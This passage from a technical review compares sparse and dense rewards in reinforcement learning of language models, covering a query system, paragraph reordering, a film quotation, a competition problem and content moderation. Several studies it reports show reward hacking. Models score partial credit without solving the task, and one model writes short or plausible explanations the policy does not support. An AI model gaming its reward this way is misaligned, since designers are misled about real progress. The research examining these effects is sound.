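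A term's weight can also be increased gradually during training. In the query system, a single model chose the relevant database columns and then wrote the query. Chen, Jian and colleagues raised the weight on query writing from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of training, so that the choice of columns could stabilize first. Final accuracy was 65.3% with this schedule and 64.5% without it.

### Direct comparisons of dense and sparse rewards

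Four experiments each compared a sparse reward with a denser one, using the same model and task. None involved writing a long text. The closest comparison for long text is the paragraph-reward experiment, in which separate rewards did better than a total given at the end. In the four experiments, "dense" mainly means partial credit for an incomplete answer, not rewards that arrive while the model is writing.

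| Task | What the model produces | Sparse reward | Denser reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing database columns | A list of columns | Gain of 2.7 points | Gain of 0.8 points |
| Putting removed paragraphs back in order | The order of two to eight options | Equal to dense on one model, much worse on another | Improved both models |
| Reproducing a film quotation | One sentence | 10% correct | Nearly 50% correct |
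| Solving one competition problem | A worked solution | 10% correct | 92% correct |

In the first comparison, from the query system, the model received the sparse reward only if it chose exactly the set of columns that had most often led to correct queries. The dense reward gave credit for covering part of any successful set and subtracted a penalty for columns that no successful query had used. With the dense reward, the whole system's accuracy fell 1.5 points below its level before reinforcement learning.

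Chen, Jian and colleagues suggest that the model converged on selections that were reasonable but incomplete. Their formula can also give full reward for selecting too many columns. If one successful query used columns A and B and another used A, C and D, choosing all four earns the full dense reward, because the selection covers a successful set and includes no column from outside the two sets. The sparse reward for that selection is zero. The dense reward therefore defined a different objective, as well as being nonzero more often.

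The dense reward for choosing columns also interfered with query writing, which had only a sparse reward. Both tasks used the same model parameters, and for much of training the updates for choosing columns were about twice as large as those for writing queries. A dense reward can therefore dominate a sparse one even when the designer weights them equally. The same could happen if a designer combined a score for every sentence with one final score for the argument.

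In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case where partial credit mattered more. They removed between two and eight paragraphs from long books, papers and programs, and trained the model to work out where each belonged. The examples averaged 49,000 tokens, but the answer was a short list of letters. The sparse reward was given only for a perfect order, while the denser one was the share of paragraphs in the right place.

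Here too, the model earned partial credit only if its answer used every option exactly once. Otherwise it could repeat one letter throughout and always place one paragraph correctly. On a test of long-document understanding, the partial-credit and sparse rewards did about equally well with LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the sparse reward caused a large drop in Qwen2.5-7B's score. Only one of the 40,320 possible orders of eight paragraphs is correct, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that training became unstable because success was so rare.

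The last two rows of the table show the same effect in an even simpler setting. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a small model to produce a particular film quotation, which it initially produced about 0.5% of the time. At that rate, 96% of groups of eight drafts contain no success, so a sparse reward gives GRPO almost no learning signal. The denser reward measured how many changes would turn the output into the quotation, which distinguished near misses from complete misses.

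For the competition problem, a judge gave credit for up to five parts of the reference solution, with later parts worth more. The untrained model solved the problem 4% of the time. After training with partial credit, it combined steps it had rarely put together before, and some of its solutions differed from the reference.

Partial credit was less useful when the model already had a fair chance of success. Clay and colleagues first taught a copy of the small model to produce the quotation 14% of the time. That copy then reached 99% with the sparse reward but did worse with the dense reward, probably because a close imitation earned almost as much as the exact words. In another run, they first trained a model to avoid the competition problem's answer. Partial credit then raised its average reward to about 0.6, which would have looked like progress to a designer who checked only the reward,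 but the model never solved the problem.

These results support giving partial credit when success is rare, but the rewards relied on a known quotation and a known solution. Nobody can list the necessary parts of an unwritten essay with the same confidence. A modern model can also write a passable report before training starts, so it is usually closer to the model that had a fair chance of success. The exception is when a requirement is strict, such as no false citations in a very long report.

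More frequent guidance can also fail because of what it contains. In the trailer experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried the densest signal, training the model to match a teacher's probabilities for every token. The teacher was a frozen copy of the original model that was given extra information. When that information was the reference answer, the trained model scored 0.277, about the same as before training. When it was a set of suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044, and the trained model's reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59.

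### A single reward that the model exploited

Using fewer terms doesn't prevent reward hacking if the remaining term leaves out something the designer wants. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts broke a policy and to explain the decision. When the reward depended only on the final label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many had almost no content. The training included no drift penalty to keep the model close to its earlier style.

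The rate of factual errors in the explanations fell during training, which made the change look like progress. Liu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the shorter text, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Training first on example explanations kept the reasoning coherent, but the model then made more factual errors. It wrote plausible arguments for the right label, but the policy did not support those arguments.

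Liu and colleagues responded by adding rewards for the quality of the reasoning, its format and its length, and they report that the combination made the explanations more faithful and consistent. Their original explanations were only a few paragraphs long, so the experiment doesn't show how a similar reward would change a long report. But the incentive would be the same for a report scored only on its final recommendation, since leaving out the analysis wouldn't lower the model's score.
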